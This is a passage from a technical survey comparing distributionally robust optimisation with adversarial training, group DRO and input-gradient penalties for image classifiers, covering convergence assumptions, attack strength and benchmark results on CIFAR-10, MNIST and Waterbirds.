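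The low dimension of the data is a more likely explanation. With τ this small, the method is close to random search, which works well in an eight-dimensional cube of perturbations. If the loss is linear with equal slopes in all eight coordinates, which is the hardest linear case, the best of 500,000 draws typically achieves about 83% of the largest possible increase, and the best of 150,000 about 80%. With the 3072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, the best of 500,000 draws achieves about 5%. The Avila results therefore give little reason to expect similar results on images.

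### Weights that grow without limit

Piat and colleagues prove two convergence results for this method. In the first, τ and N stay fixed, and if the weights stay bounded, the limit points of training are approximately critical for the pointwise robust risk. In the second, τ falls and N rises so that exp(R/τ)/√N goes to zero, and the program projects the weights into a chosen bounded, convex set after every step. Both results also assume bounded inputs, which is a mild condition for pixel values.

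Bounded weights are a stronger assumption, because cross-entropy can push the weights towards infinity. For example, the loss log(1 + exp(−θ)) decreases everywhere in θ, so gradient descent increases θ without bound, roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps. This can also happen in robust training. If the network correctly classifies every allowed perturbation of every training example, scaling up its last layer lowers all the losses, so no finite weights are optimal. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, prevents this but changes the objective.

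Projection keeps the weights bounded but weakens the theorem's conclusion. If θ is restricted to [−5, 5] in the example above, training ends at 5, where the slope is −0.0067. This point is critical in the theorem's sense because no allowed move lowers the loss. A larger set would have a smaller slope at its edge but a larger R. In logistic regression, R grows almost in proportion to the radius of the set, so doubling the radius roughly squares exp(R/τ).

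Mu and Klabjan need no such assumption for ordinary training. They prove that T steps of gradient descent on a network with L layers reduce the squared gradient at a rate of T^(−1/L), from any starting weights and at any width. The activations must be smooth, and the step size must be small enough for the current weights and loss. At this rate, halving the gradient takes 4ᴸ times as many steps, which is 64 times as many for three layers and about a million times as many for ten. Deeper networks also converged more slowly in their CIFAR-10 experiments. The theorem covers exact gradients of the average loss for a network with a single output, so it doesn't extend to random batches or to an adversary.

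### Smoothness along the training path

A defender of the smoothness assumption can reply that it only has to hold where training actually goes. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, measured local smoothness while training AWD-LSTM, a recurrent language model. It varied greatly over the run and tended to be high where the gradient was large. They proposed the condition

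‖∇²f‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁·‖∇f‖

where ‖∇²f‖ is the largest curvature in any direction. The generalised smoothness that Jin and colleagues derive for reweighted objectives is a version of it.

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on linear networks, where the gradient and the second derivatives both contain products of the weight matrices and so tend to grow together. They also prove that clipping the gradient helps under this condition. Gradient descent with a fixed step size can need a number of steps nearly proportional to L₁ times the largest gradient norm among points whose loss is no higher than the starting loss. The bound for clipped gradient descent doesn't contain that norm. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that normalised steps converged much faster than ordinary ones on the chi-squared objective.

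Later measurements support the condition on larger networks:

- *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD* (2022) studied a two-layer transformer for language modelling and a six-layer one for translation. For each step, it compares the gradient at the start with gradients at five points along the way, and takes the largest ratio of gradient change to distance.
- *Gluon* (2025) fitted the condition to separate groups of weights in NanoGPT-124M, a small language model. Norms chosen for each group gave a better fit than the Euclidean norm.
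- *Mirror Descent Under Generalized Smoothness* (2025) found a consistent fit for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 as well as for language models.
- *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) reports L₀ ≈ 0 and L₁ ≈ 1.3 for the embedding layer of NanoGPT-124M, which means that local smoothness there was almost proportional to the gradient.

These experiments all measured ordinary training losses, but the theorem of Jin and colleagues requires the condition for J(θ, η), in the Euclidean norm over all the variables together. Measuring J directly would be a useful test, because their general theorem needs only generalised smoothness and the matching noise condition for J, regardless of how the individual losses behave.

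A good fit along one path also doesn't establish the condition everywhere. The loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has zero gradient at w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, but its curvature there is about 200. As w₁ grows along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, the curvature increases without bound while the gradient stays zero, so no L₀ and L₁ satisfy the condition for all weights. With a single training example, the reweighted objective Ψ equals the loss, so it violates the condition too. Mu and Klabjan likewise conclude that deep networks don't satisfy the condition in general.

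The optimization path depends on the step size. On a quadratic function, gradient descent with step size s diverges if the curvature exceeds 2/s. *Glocal Smoothness* (2025) points to the "edge of stability", the observation that in several settings the curvature of a network's loss adapts to the step size. The standard theory derives a safe step size from a known smoothness constant. If that constant changes with the step size, a value measured in one run may not be valid for a run with a different step size.

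### Convergence without smoothness

Another body of theory does not assume smoothness. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and co-authors, and separately Bolte and Pauwels, study stochastic gradient methods on tame functions, and Piat and colleagues build on this work. Roughly, a function is tame if finitely many equations and inequalities describe its graph within any bounded box. These may involve polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. Networks made of ReLUs, max-pooling or ELUs are tame, and so is cross-entropy. The function sin(1/x) is not tame, because it oscillates infinitely often near zero.

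Along a path, a tame function's rate of change at almost every moment equals the velocity multiplied by any Clarke gradient at that point. For |θ|, the slope is ambiguous only at zero. A path either crosses zero in an instant or stays there with zero velocity, so it makes no difference which slope between −1 and 1 a program uses there. Moving against a Clarke gradient therefore lowers the function until the path reaches a critical point. Stochastic gradient descent follows such paths ever more closely if its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate but sum to infinity, and the weights stay bounded. Its limit points are then critical with probability 1.

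Software can return a slope that isn't a Clarke gradient. The function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But most programs set the slope of a ReLU to 0 at zero, so they compute a slope of 0 for this function at x = 0. Bolte and Pauwels allow for such errors by replacing Clarke gradients with conservative fields. These fields obey the sum and chain rules that programs use, and they agree with the Clarke gradients almost everywhere.

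This theory covers ordinary training of ReLU networks. It should also cover the sampled log-mean-exp, which combines finitely many losses through sums, exponentials and a logarithm. It doesn't cover the exact maximum over perturbations for ReLU networks because, according to Piat and colleagues, the corresponding rule for conservative fields is still an open problem. They instead assume that ∇ℓ is continuous, which is why they use ELUs. Training a ReLU network on the sampled surrogate can therefore converge to a critical point of the surrogate that isn't guaranteed to be nearly critical for the pointwise robust risk. Even where the theory applies, it gives no convergence rate, so it can't show how many epochs are enough.

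### From a stationary point to a robust model

Even if a network meets every condition and training reaches a zero gradient, the network may still be useless. For example, a ReLU or ELU network with at least two layers, no biases and all weights set to zero assigns each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 whatever the input, so its loss is always 2.3 and no adversary can raise it. Its gradient is zero for every example and every perturbation, because the gradient for each layer is a product that includes the weights or outputs of other layers. Zero weights are therefore a stationary point of the transport-penalised, log-mean-exp, Sinkhorn and reweighted objectives, even though the network's accuracy is only 10% on balanced classes. Random starting weights and noisy gradients usually keep training away from this point, but the convergence theorems don't exclude it.

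A small but nonzero gradient guarantees even less, because the distance to the nearest critical point can be much larger than the gradient. For the function θ⁴, the gradient at θ = 0.01 is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the distance to the critical point at 0 is 2,500 times the gradient. Piat and colleagues prove that, under a boundedness condition, the distance to the nearest critical point goes to zero with the approximation error in the gradient, but their theorem doesn't show how fast.

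The value of the objective at the final weights is more informative than its gradient only if it bounds the worst-case loss from above, as it does with the transport penalty when the inner maxima are exact. A network trained on the sampled log-mean-exp must still handle perturbations that weren't sampled in training.

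## Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for harmful perturbations by gradient ascent instead of smoothing the maximum. Its standard form is PGD training, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018). A smoothed objective must outperform PGD training if the threat is an attack on individual inputs.

### How PGD training works

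Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most r. One update of the weights has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples and start each perturbation δ at a random point in the allowed region.
2. Move every pixel by a fixed amount s in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + s·sign(∇ℓ), where ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the input at z + δ.
3. Clip δ so that no pixel has changed by more than r and all pixel values remain valid.
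4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run K times.
5. Move θ down the gradient of the loss at the perturbed examples, treating the perturbations as fixed.

Typical PGD settings for CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, are a radius r = 8/255, a step size s = 2/255 and K = 10 steps. With a single step of size r from the original image, PGD becomes the fast gradient method. Sinha and colleagues describe the objective behind PGD training as the constrained version of their penalty problem, with a hard limit on how far each example can move instead of a penalty for moving it.

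### Why this is a ball of infinite order

In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, Staib and Jegelka (2017) relate the pointwise robust risk at radius r to the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball of the same radius, with the Wasserstein distance defined using the pth root. For every order p, the worst-case risk over the ball is at least as large as the pointwise robust risk, because moving each example by at most r keeps the resulting distribution inside the ball.

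The two risks are equal when the Wasserstein distance has infinite order. A transport plan can then reach every distribution in the ball of radius r without moving any probability farther than r. The loss at each destination is therefore at most the largest loss within r of the starting point, so the expected loss under any distribution in the ball is at most the pointwise risk.

For the same radius, a lower order gives the adversary a larger ball. The infinite-order adversary is therefore the weakest of the family, as García Trillos and García Trillos (2021) note in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*.

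Staib and Jegelka give a reason to train against a stronger adversary. Suppose the training data lie within Wasserstein distance r₁ of the true distribution. The worst-case risk at radius r₁ + r₂ around the training data then bounds the pointwise risk at radius r₂ on the true distribution from above, by the triangle inequality. But r₁ may be large. The general bound on r₁ in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* shrinks like n^(−1/m) for n examples of dimension m, and this factor is 0.996 for 50,000 images with m = 3072. Photographs probably lie near a set of much lower dimension, which would improve the rate.

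Staib and Jegelka's algorithm stores a separate budget for each training example. The adversary pools the budgets of a batch, redistributes them and records the new values. On MNIST, a multi-step version at order 2 resisted iterated fast gradient attacks better than the transport penalty did, but only about as well as single-step pointwise training. Iterated pointwise training did best. Staib and Jegelka suggest that the distributional search may have stopped short of its optimum, or that making the network resist a stronger adversary raised its pointwise loss. The test also used the same kind of attack as iterated pointwise training.

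### One framework for PGD training, TRADES and MART

TRADES doesn't fit the DRO formula directly because it compares predictions for the clean and perturbed images, whereas a DRO adversary replaces the clean image with the perturbed one. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) solves this by giving each example two copies of its input. The transport cost of changing the second copy or the label is infinite, so the adversary can change only the first copy.

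Write x for the clean copy, x′ for the perturbed one, CE for the cross-entropy loss and β for a weight. Different losses then reproduce different methods:

- PGD training, with a clean term: CE(x) + β·CE(x′)
- TRADES: CE(x) + β·KL(prediction at x′, prediction at x)
- MART: BCE(x) + β·(1 − p)·KL(prediction at x′, prediction at x)

In MART, p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label of the clean image, so uncertain examples get more weight. BCE is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the most likely wrong label.

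Bui and colleagues recover the pointwise methods exactly by making the transport cost infinite beyond distance r and setting the budget for the average cost to r. Every example can then move the full distance within the budget, so the examples no longer compete for it. The theorem shows that existing methods are special cases of the framework, but it gives no reason to expect its other cases to do better.

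The version they train replaces the wall at r with a slope. For a movement of length d beyond r, the cost is

r + (d − r)/τ

where a smaller τ makes the slope steeper. The adversary follows the gradient of the loss and the pull of γ times this cost, without any clipping to the ball. After each batch, γ rises if the average cost exceeds r and falls otherwise. The user can therefore choose a radius, whereas the transport penalty of Sinha and colleagues fixes γ.

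In a test on two-dimensional data, γ fell to zero from every starting value. This would be harmless under a hard constraint, but it removes a soft penalty, so only the number and size of the ascent steps limit the adversary. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations stayed close to the norm ball. At the end of training, 78% of the pixel changes exceeded the limit, but none by more than 10%.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for WideResNet-34-10, a large convolutional network, on the full CIFAR-10 test set. AWP also perturbs the weights during training.

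| Training method | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.93 | 55.04 | 52.12 |
| PGD training, soft ball | 84.60 | 55.71 | 52.98 |
| TRADES | 85.70 | 56.97 | 53.82 |
| TRADES, soft ball | 84.93 | 57.35 | 54.45 |
| AWP | 85.57 | 57.78 | 53.91 |
| AWP, soft ball | 85.51 | 58.65 | 54.40 |

Under AutoAttack, the soft ball raises accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 points. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.5 points, so any single gain is weak evidence, though all three are positive. With a smaller ResNet-18 the gains were 0.8 to 2.3 points, but these were measured with AutoAttack on only 1,000 images.

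The differences on MNIST were much bigger when attacks exceeded the training radius. After training at 0.3, TRADES kept 0.6% accuracy under a PGD attack of size 0.4, while its soft version kept 94.5%. The soft version may have done better only because it trained on larger perturbations. Bui and colleagues checked this explanation on CIFAR-10 by raising the radius of PGD training from 0.031 to 0.034, the average size that the soft perturbations reached. This gained 0.75 points on average over six attack sizes, compared with 3.08 for the soft ball. The explanation could still hold for MNIST, where the gap is far larger.

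### Attacks that share a budget

Networks that resist pointwise attacks can still be weak against an attacker who moves some images farther than others. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* constructs such attacks from a first-order approximation. Let gᵢ be the length of the loss gradient at example i, measured in the norm that matches the attack. At order 2, the best small attack moves each example by

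r·gᵢ/√(average of gⱼ²)

If two examples have gradient lengths of 1 and 3, they move by about 0.45r and 1.34r. The average loss rises by 2.24r, compared with 2r if both move by r. At infinite order, all examples move equally far, and the repeated version of the attack is ordinary PGD.

The attack also needs a suitable loss. Cross-entropy keeps rising after the network misclassifies an image, so the attacker wastes budget on images that are already misclassified. The paper's alternative, ReDLR, is zero for misclassified images. For a correctly classified image, it is minus the gap between the two highest class scores, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.

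The next table gives the average accuracy (%) of networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks with their robustness scores. All shared-budget attacks use order 2.

| Attack | Limit per pixel, 8/255 | Euclidean limit, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.66 | 75.78 |
| Shared budget, cross-entropy | 61.32 | 74.62 |
| Shared budget, DLR (without the zero) | 79.00 | 78.69 |
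| Shared budget, ReDLR | 45.46 | 61.69 |

An order-2 attacker, who shares one budget across all images, can copy any pointwise attack of the same radius, so accuracy against the best shared-budget attack can't be higher than against the best pointwise one. The figures of 61% and 79% in the first column therefore come from weak attacks. With ReDLR, sharing the budget lowers these networks' accuracy by another 12 to 14 points. Images that the network already misclassifies need no perturbation and images near the decision boundary need little, which leaves more budget for the rest.

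The same paper estimates accuracy under attack from average losses alone. Suppose a network classifies 90% of images correctly, with an average loss of 0.2 on those and 2.2 on the others. Its overall loss is 0.4. If an attack raises this to 0.8 and the whole increase comes from new mistakes, accuracy falls to 70%, because 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 2.2 = 0.8. If part of the increase comes from images that remain correct, fewer can have changed. In general, the share of the clean accuracy that survives is at least

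(loss on mistakes − loss under attack)/(loss on mistakes − clean loss)

up to an error that vanishes faster than r. For 100 images on a WideResNet-28-10, computing the bounds took 0.55 seconds, compared with 401 for AutoAttack. But the formula assumes that an attack barely changes the distribution of images within the correct and the incorrect group. At 8/255, the supposed lower bound was above the measured accuracy for some networks, so it is a quick estimate and not a certificate.

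### Fine-tuning against a shared budget

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* tests whether further training can repair this weakness. It replaces the pointwise adversary in TRADES with an order-2 adversary and trains existing RobustBench networks for up to 20 more epochs on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The adversary uses ReDLR, but the weights are trained on cross-entropy because ReDLR has zero gradient on misclassified images. The adversary's budget for each batch is proportional to the root-mean-square length of that batch's gradients.

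The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning, with 20-step attacks of size 8/255.

| Starting network | Clean | Pointwise attack | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 only | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| Filtered training data, CIFAR-10 only | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Additional real images | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
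| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

Accuracy against a shared budget rose for every network. Pointwise accuracy rose only for the two networks trained without extra data, and the paper attributes the drops in the others to fine-tuning on the original CIFAR-10 images alone. The figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because training and testing used the same kind of attack, and an earlier section described stronger shared-budget attacks. Twenty more epochs of ordinary TRADES would be a useful control.

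### A gradient penalty in place of a search

For small radii, training can avoid the search altogether. García Trillos and García Trillos prove that, for orders from 2 to infinity, the worst-case risk equals

average loss + r·(average of gᵢ^q)^(1/q)

up to an error of order r², where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The error bound holds for all weights at once if the second derivatives of the loss in the input have a common bound.

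*DRO-Augment Framework* (Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis, 2025) combines this penalty with data augmentation. Each update first distorts the batch with Mixup (blending images), AugMix (applying varied distortions) or NoisyMix (injecting noise), then minimises the loss plus a multiple of the average gradient length. The stated objective allows any q, but the printed algorithm averages the plain gradient lengths, which corresponds to q = 1 and therefore to infinite order. The algorithm thus penalises the effect of the same pointwise adversary that PGD training approximates.

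Under 20-step PGD attacks of size 8/255, the penalty raised NoisyMix's accuracy from 72.8% to 80.9% on MNIST and from 28.7% to 33.5% on Fashion-MNIST. The average gains over all augmentation methods and attack sizes were 7 points on MNIST and 5 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with blur, noise and other natural corruptions, the overall gain was about 1.1 points, though gains were typically 2 to 5 points on several kinds of noise and blur.

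The comparison contains no PGD-trained network, and its plain baseline looks broken. The baseline scores 9.74% on MNIST at all three attack sizes, which is the proportion of eights in the test set, so it may have labelled every image as an 8. The results support adding the penalty to augmentation, mainly for natural corruptions, but they don't show that it can replace adversarial training.

### What is proved about the training

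PGD training has some convergence theory of its own. The result of Piat and colleagues for the unsmoothed pointwise risk applies when the search finds an exact worst perturbation. In logistic regression it can, because the worst perturbation of Euclidean length r reduces the score of the correct label by r‖θ‖. The loss becomes

log(1 + exp(−y·θᵀx + r‖θ‖))

This is convex in θ, so suitable gradient methods approach its minimum. *Convergence of adversarial training in overparametrized neural networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019), cited in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024), studies convergence for networks with very many weights. If the attack is inexact, convergence still concerns only the perturbations it finds.

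The transport penalty has a stronger convergence theorem, which gives an explicit rate even when the loss is non-convex and the search is inexact, but standard ReLU networks don't meet its conditions. The soft-ball and shared-budget methods change the objective but add no convergence proof, and Staib and Jegelka leave the convergence of their algorithm to future work.

### Computation per update

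The table compares the approximate computation per training example in each update, using settings from the experiments. An input gradient takes roughly as much computation as a weight gradient.

| Method | What the adversary may do | Work per example |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 1 weight gradient |
| KL or chi-squared reweighting | Reweight examples | 1 weight gradient |
| PGD training | Move each example by up to r | 10 input gradients, 1 weight gradient |
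| Soft ball | Move examples beyond r at a steep price | 10 input gradients, 1 weight gradient |
| Transport penalty | Move examples at a fixed price | 15 input gradients, 1 weight gradient |
| Order-2 fine-tuning | Share a budget across examples | 28 input gradients, 1 weight gradient |
| Sampled log-mean-exp | Reweight random perturbations within r | At least 150,000 losses and their weighted gradient (Avila) |

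For each batch of 512 images, order-2 fine-tuning needs 20 input gradients for the attack and eight more to estimate the average gradient length on 4,000 images. The transport penalty therefore has no real speed advantage over PGD training.

### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

An attack can show that an image is vulnerable but not that it is safe, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Gradient attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, multiplying all of a network's class scores by 100 never changes its predictions, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But if the correct class originally scored 5 higher than any other, the probabilities of the wrong classes fall to about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy then becomes zero, and PGD doesn't move.

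The DLR loss avoids this failure because it is a ratio of score differences, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. One of the four attacks in AutoAttack uses no gradients. The difference between PGD and AutoAttack matters even for networks without unusual scaling. The TRADES network in the fine-tuning table scored 57.1% under 20-step PGD, but Bui and colleagues list it at 53.1% under AutoAttack. This four-point gap is larger than the three points that fine-tuning added under pointwise PGD.

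This check is especially important for smoothed objectives, because they often shrink the loss gradient near the training examples, and PGD depends on that gradient. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, is a further test. If a network adds noise to its inputs, for instance, the attacker should follow the gradient of the average loss over many draws of the noise. AutoAttack gives every image the same radius, so testing a claim of robustness to a budget shared across images requires an attack that can divide the budget unevenly among them.

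Distributionally robust methods trail the leaders on pointwise benchmarks in the available results. In 2022, the best soft-ball network reached 54.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, while RobustBench listed 56.17% for a combination of AWP and TRADES. By February 2025, leading networks of similar size, trained pointwise on 20 million synthetic images, reached about 71% under 20-step PGD, though they would score lower under AutoAttack. Fine-tuning them against a shared budget lowered their PGD accuracy. These figures are too old to show the best results as of late 2026.

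### Which method suits which threat

If an attacker can change every input by up to a known amount, PGD training or TRADES is the better starting point, and a soft ball may add a little accuracy. A shared budget suits uneven errors, for example when a few sensors drift far and most hardly drift. For such errors, order-2 fine-tuning is worth trying if some loss of clean accuracy is acceptable.

The transport penalty is preferable when the radius is small, the network is smooth, and a bound on the loss matters more than accuracy under large attacks. Log-mean-exp is practical for data with few features, such as Avila, where it roughly matched PGD training. If the inputs stay the same but the mix of examples changes, reweighting addresses the problem directly and adds almost no computation.

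## Comparison with other robust learning methods

### Training for the worst group

When somebody has labelled groups in the training data, reweighting can protect whole groups instead of single examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over groups k of Lₖ(θ)

where Lₖ is the average loss over the training examples in group k. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, including mixtures in which a group with 1% of the training data makes up all of it. It excludes any change within a group.

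Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied the method in deep networks. In their Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network can therefore classify most images correctly from the background alone. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, hair colour is correlated with gender. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction.

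Their algorithm keeps a share πₖ for each group and alternates two updates:

πₖ ← πₖ·exp(ν·Lₖ), followed by rescaling so that the shares sum to 1
θ ← θ minus a small step along the gradient of Σ πₖ·Lₖ

For two groups with equal shares and losses of 0.1 and 2, a step size ν of 0.1 raises the second group's share from 0.5 to 0.55 after one update and 0.87 after ten, if the losses stay the same. Sagawa and colleagues found that an older algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at every step, was unstable in some settings. They prove that with their own algorithm, the error in the worst-group risk falls like 1/√T after T steps for convex, bounded losses, but they have no such theorem for deep networks. Its running time was within 5% of that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

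### Networks that fit every training example

The table gives test accuracy on the worst group in per cent, first for ERM and then for group DRO.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, both methods classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly. If every training loss is near zero, every weighted average of the losses is near zero too, so the adversary can barely raise the loss by changing the weights. The same argument applies to KL, chi-squared and CVaR reweighting. An adversary that moves inputs can still find inputs with positive loss, and Sagawa and colleagues note that the Wasserstein set of Sinha and colleagues keeps the training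 loss from vanishing.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* concludes that group DRO brings no improvement when networks fit the training set almost perfectly, but in its own Waterbirds results, group DRO raises worst-group test accuracy by 17 points. Such a gain is possible because two networks that fit the training set equally well can still perform differently on new data.

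A strong weight penalty prevents the network from fitting every training example, so the training objective affects which ones it gets wrong. On Waterbirds, ERM fit the rare group poorly and classified only 35.7% of its worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Under group DRO, accuracy still fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Adding C/√nₖ to each group's loss, where nₖ is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, gives small groups more weight in training. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

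The very low ERM figures in the table exaggerate the benefit, because ERM does better with other settings. After separate tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI was:

- 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% for ERM
- 88.0%, 83.3% and 64.8% for sampling every group equally often
- 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO

Balancing the groups accounts for most of the gain on the two image datasets, but on MultiNLI only group DRO helped. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0% with ERM to 93.5% with group DRO. For non-convex losses, fixed weights may be unable to match group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues construct a two-example problem in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising the loss under any fixed weights gives 1.0.

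### Why the weights may not affect the final network

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analyses every method that takes gradient steps on a weighted average of the training losses, including methods that change the weights during training. It starts with a linear model, θ·x, and the squared loss. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so the weights affect how far θ moves along each input but can't introduce a new direction.

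When a linear model with parameters θ is trained from zero on the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) with targets 1 and −1, θ can only take the form a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1). Fitting both targets then requires a = 1 and b = −1, so θ ends at (1, −1, 0) whether the examples have weights of 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.99 and 0.01. Other values of θ, such as (0, −2, 1), also fit both targets, but training from zero cannot reach them.

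In general, the parameters that training converges to don't depend on the sample weights if the inputs are linearly independent and the training loss goes to zero. The loss goes to zero if the sample weights converge to positive values and the learning rate is small. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model on six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters θ.

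A very wide network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights during training. For such networks and the squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that the final predictions under reweighting and ERM differ by an amount of order (width)^(−1/4). Adding a weight penalty doesn't increase this difference much if the network still fits the data closely, because as the width grows, the difference is at most of order the square root of the final training loss. This agrees with the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, where group DRO did best with regularisation strong enough to reduce training accuracy.

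With the logistic loss, the weights of a linear classifier grow without limit, but their direction approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest margin, however the training examples are weighted. The corresponding result for wide networks needs a weight penalty.

These theorems assume very wide, fully connected networks and unlimited training time, so they don't rule out the gains that earlier sections reported for convolutional networks after a fixed number of epochs. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but they cite two benchmark studies in which robust methods brought no significant improvement on real applications even with early stopping. One remedy they propose is changing the loss. For example, dividing the class scores by different constants for different classes changes where training ends, while adding constants to the scores only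 changes the path.

### Group methods on recent benchmarks

Newer comparisons partly rely on old figures. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists group DRO at 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% on the same three datasets. These figures and their error margins are identical to the original results, which suggests that nobody retrained the networks. In the same table, MAPLE, which uses no group labels for the training examples, reaches 91.7%, 88.0% and 72.7%. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, group DRO scores 70.0% and a simpler reweighting method scores 72.0%, a difference within the error margins.

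Group DRO is still a standard baseline, but *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports higher worst-group accuracy for its own method than for group DRO and the other baselines on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and ColorMNIST.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used a harder test, with little data and misleading correlations that were as strong in the validation set as in the training set. Each method was applied to a network that had already learned the wrong feature. Methods based on explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data. The most consistent method adds training images altered just enough to change the network's decision. Bender also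 led the 2023 paper that introduced that method, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

The same study found that the validation sets contained too few rare examples to choose settings reliably, and that an automatic tool for finding groups performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that groups shrink quickly with several misleading features. For example, two classes and three yes-or-no features give 16 groups.

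A small group may also be a poor sample of its population. Jo, Kim and Chae therefore surround each group with an infinite-order Wasserstein ball in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). They measure distance between the outputs of the last hidden layer and set the radius in proportion to 1/√nₖ, where nₖ is the group's size, so a group of 56 images gets a radius ten times that of a group of 5,600. They report strong results when the rare groups differ between training and test data, a setting in which they found existing methods consistently failed.

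### Penalising input gradients

The gradient penalty from the previous section needs no group labels and protects against small changes to the inputs. It comes from expanding the Wasserstein worst-case risk for a small radius r.

Suppose the adversary moves example i, whose loss gradient has length gᵢ, by a distance dᵢ. To first order, the loss rises by at most gᵢdᵢ, and it rises by exactly this much if the movement follows the gradient. At order p, the budget requires the average of dᵢᵖ to be at most rᵖ. Hölder's inequality then gives

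average of gᵢdᵢ ≤ r·(average of gᵢ^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

with equality when the adversary uses the whole budget and makes dᵢ proportional to gᵢ^(q−1). To first order, the worst-case risk is therefore the average loss plus r times this gradient norm.

If the curvature of the loss never exceeds C, the first-order estimate for example i is off by at most C·dᵢ²/2. For orders of 2 and above, the average of dᵢ² is at most r², so the total error is at most C·r²/2. This argument fails at order 1 because an adversary can move 1% of the examples by 100r each, which makes the average squared movement 100r².

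The penalty can still miss most of the possible increase in loss when the gradient is small. For an image with a gradient length of 0.01, a curvature of 1 and a radius r of 0.1, the penalty is 0.001, but the loss can rise by about 0.006. García Trillos and García Trillos derive second-order corrections for such cases. For pointwise attacks, one correction adds r²/2 times the average curvature along the gradient, which is 0.005 in this example. They instead penalise the largest positive curvature in any direction when gradients are very small relative to r.

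One approach for deep networks uses residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, and treats the layers as steps of a differential equation. Ordinary training tracks the layer values and the sensitivity of the loss to them. The gradient penalty adds two more quantities of the same size at each layer, which doubles the total whatever the input dimension m. Storing all the second derivatives for one CIFAR-10 image would take 3072², or about 9.4 million, numbers. Estimating the largest curvature from random directions can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with m. The proposed alternative is to average the positive curvature over random directions, which gives less weight to the single worst direction.

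The order also affects training with small batches. At infinite order, the penalty is a plain average of gradient lengths, so a batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. At finite orders, the penalty is an average raised to the power 1/q, so the batch estimate is biased.

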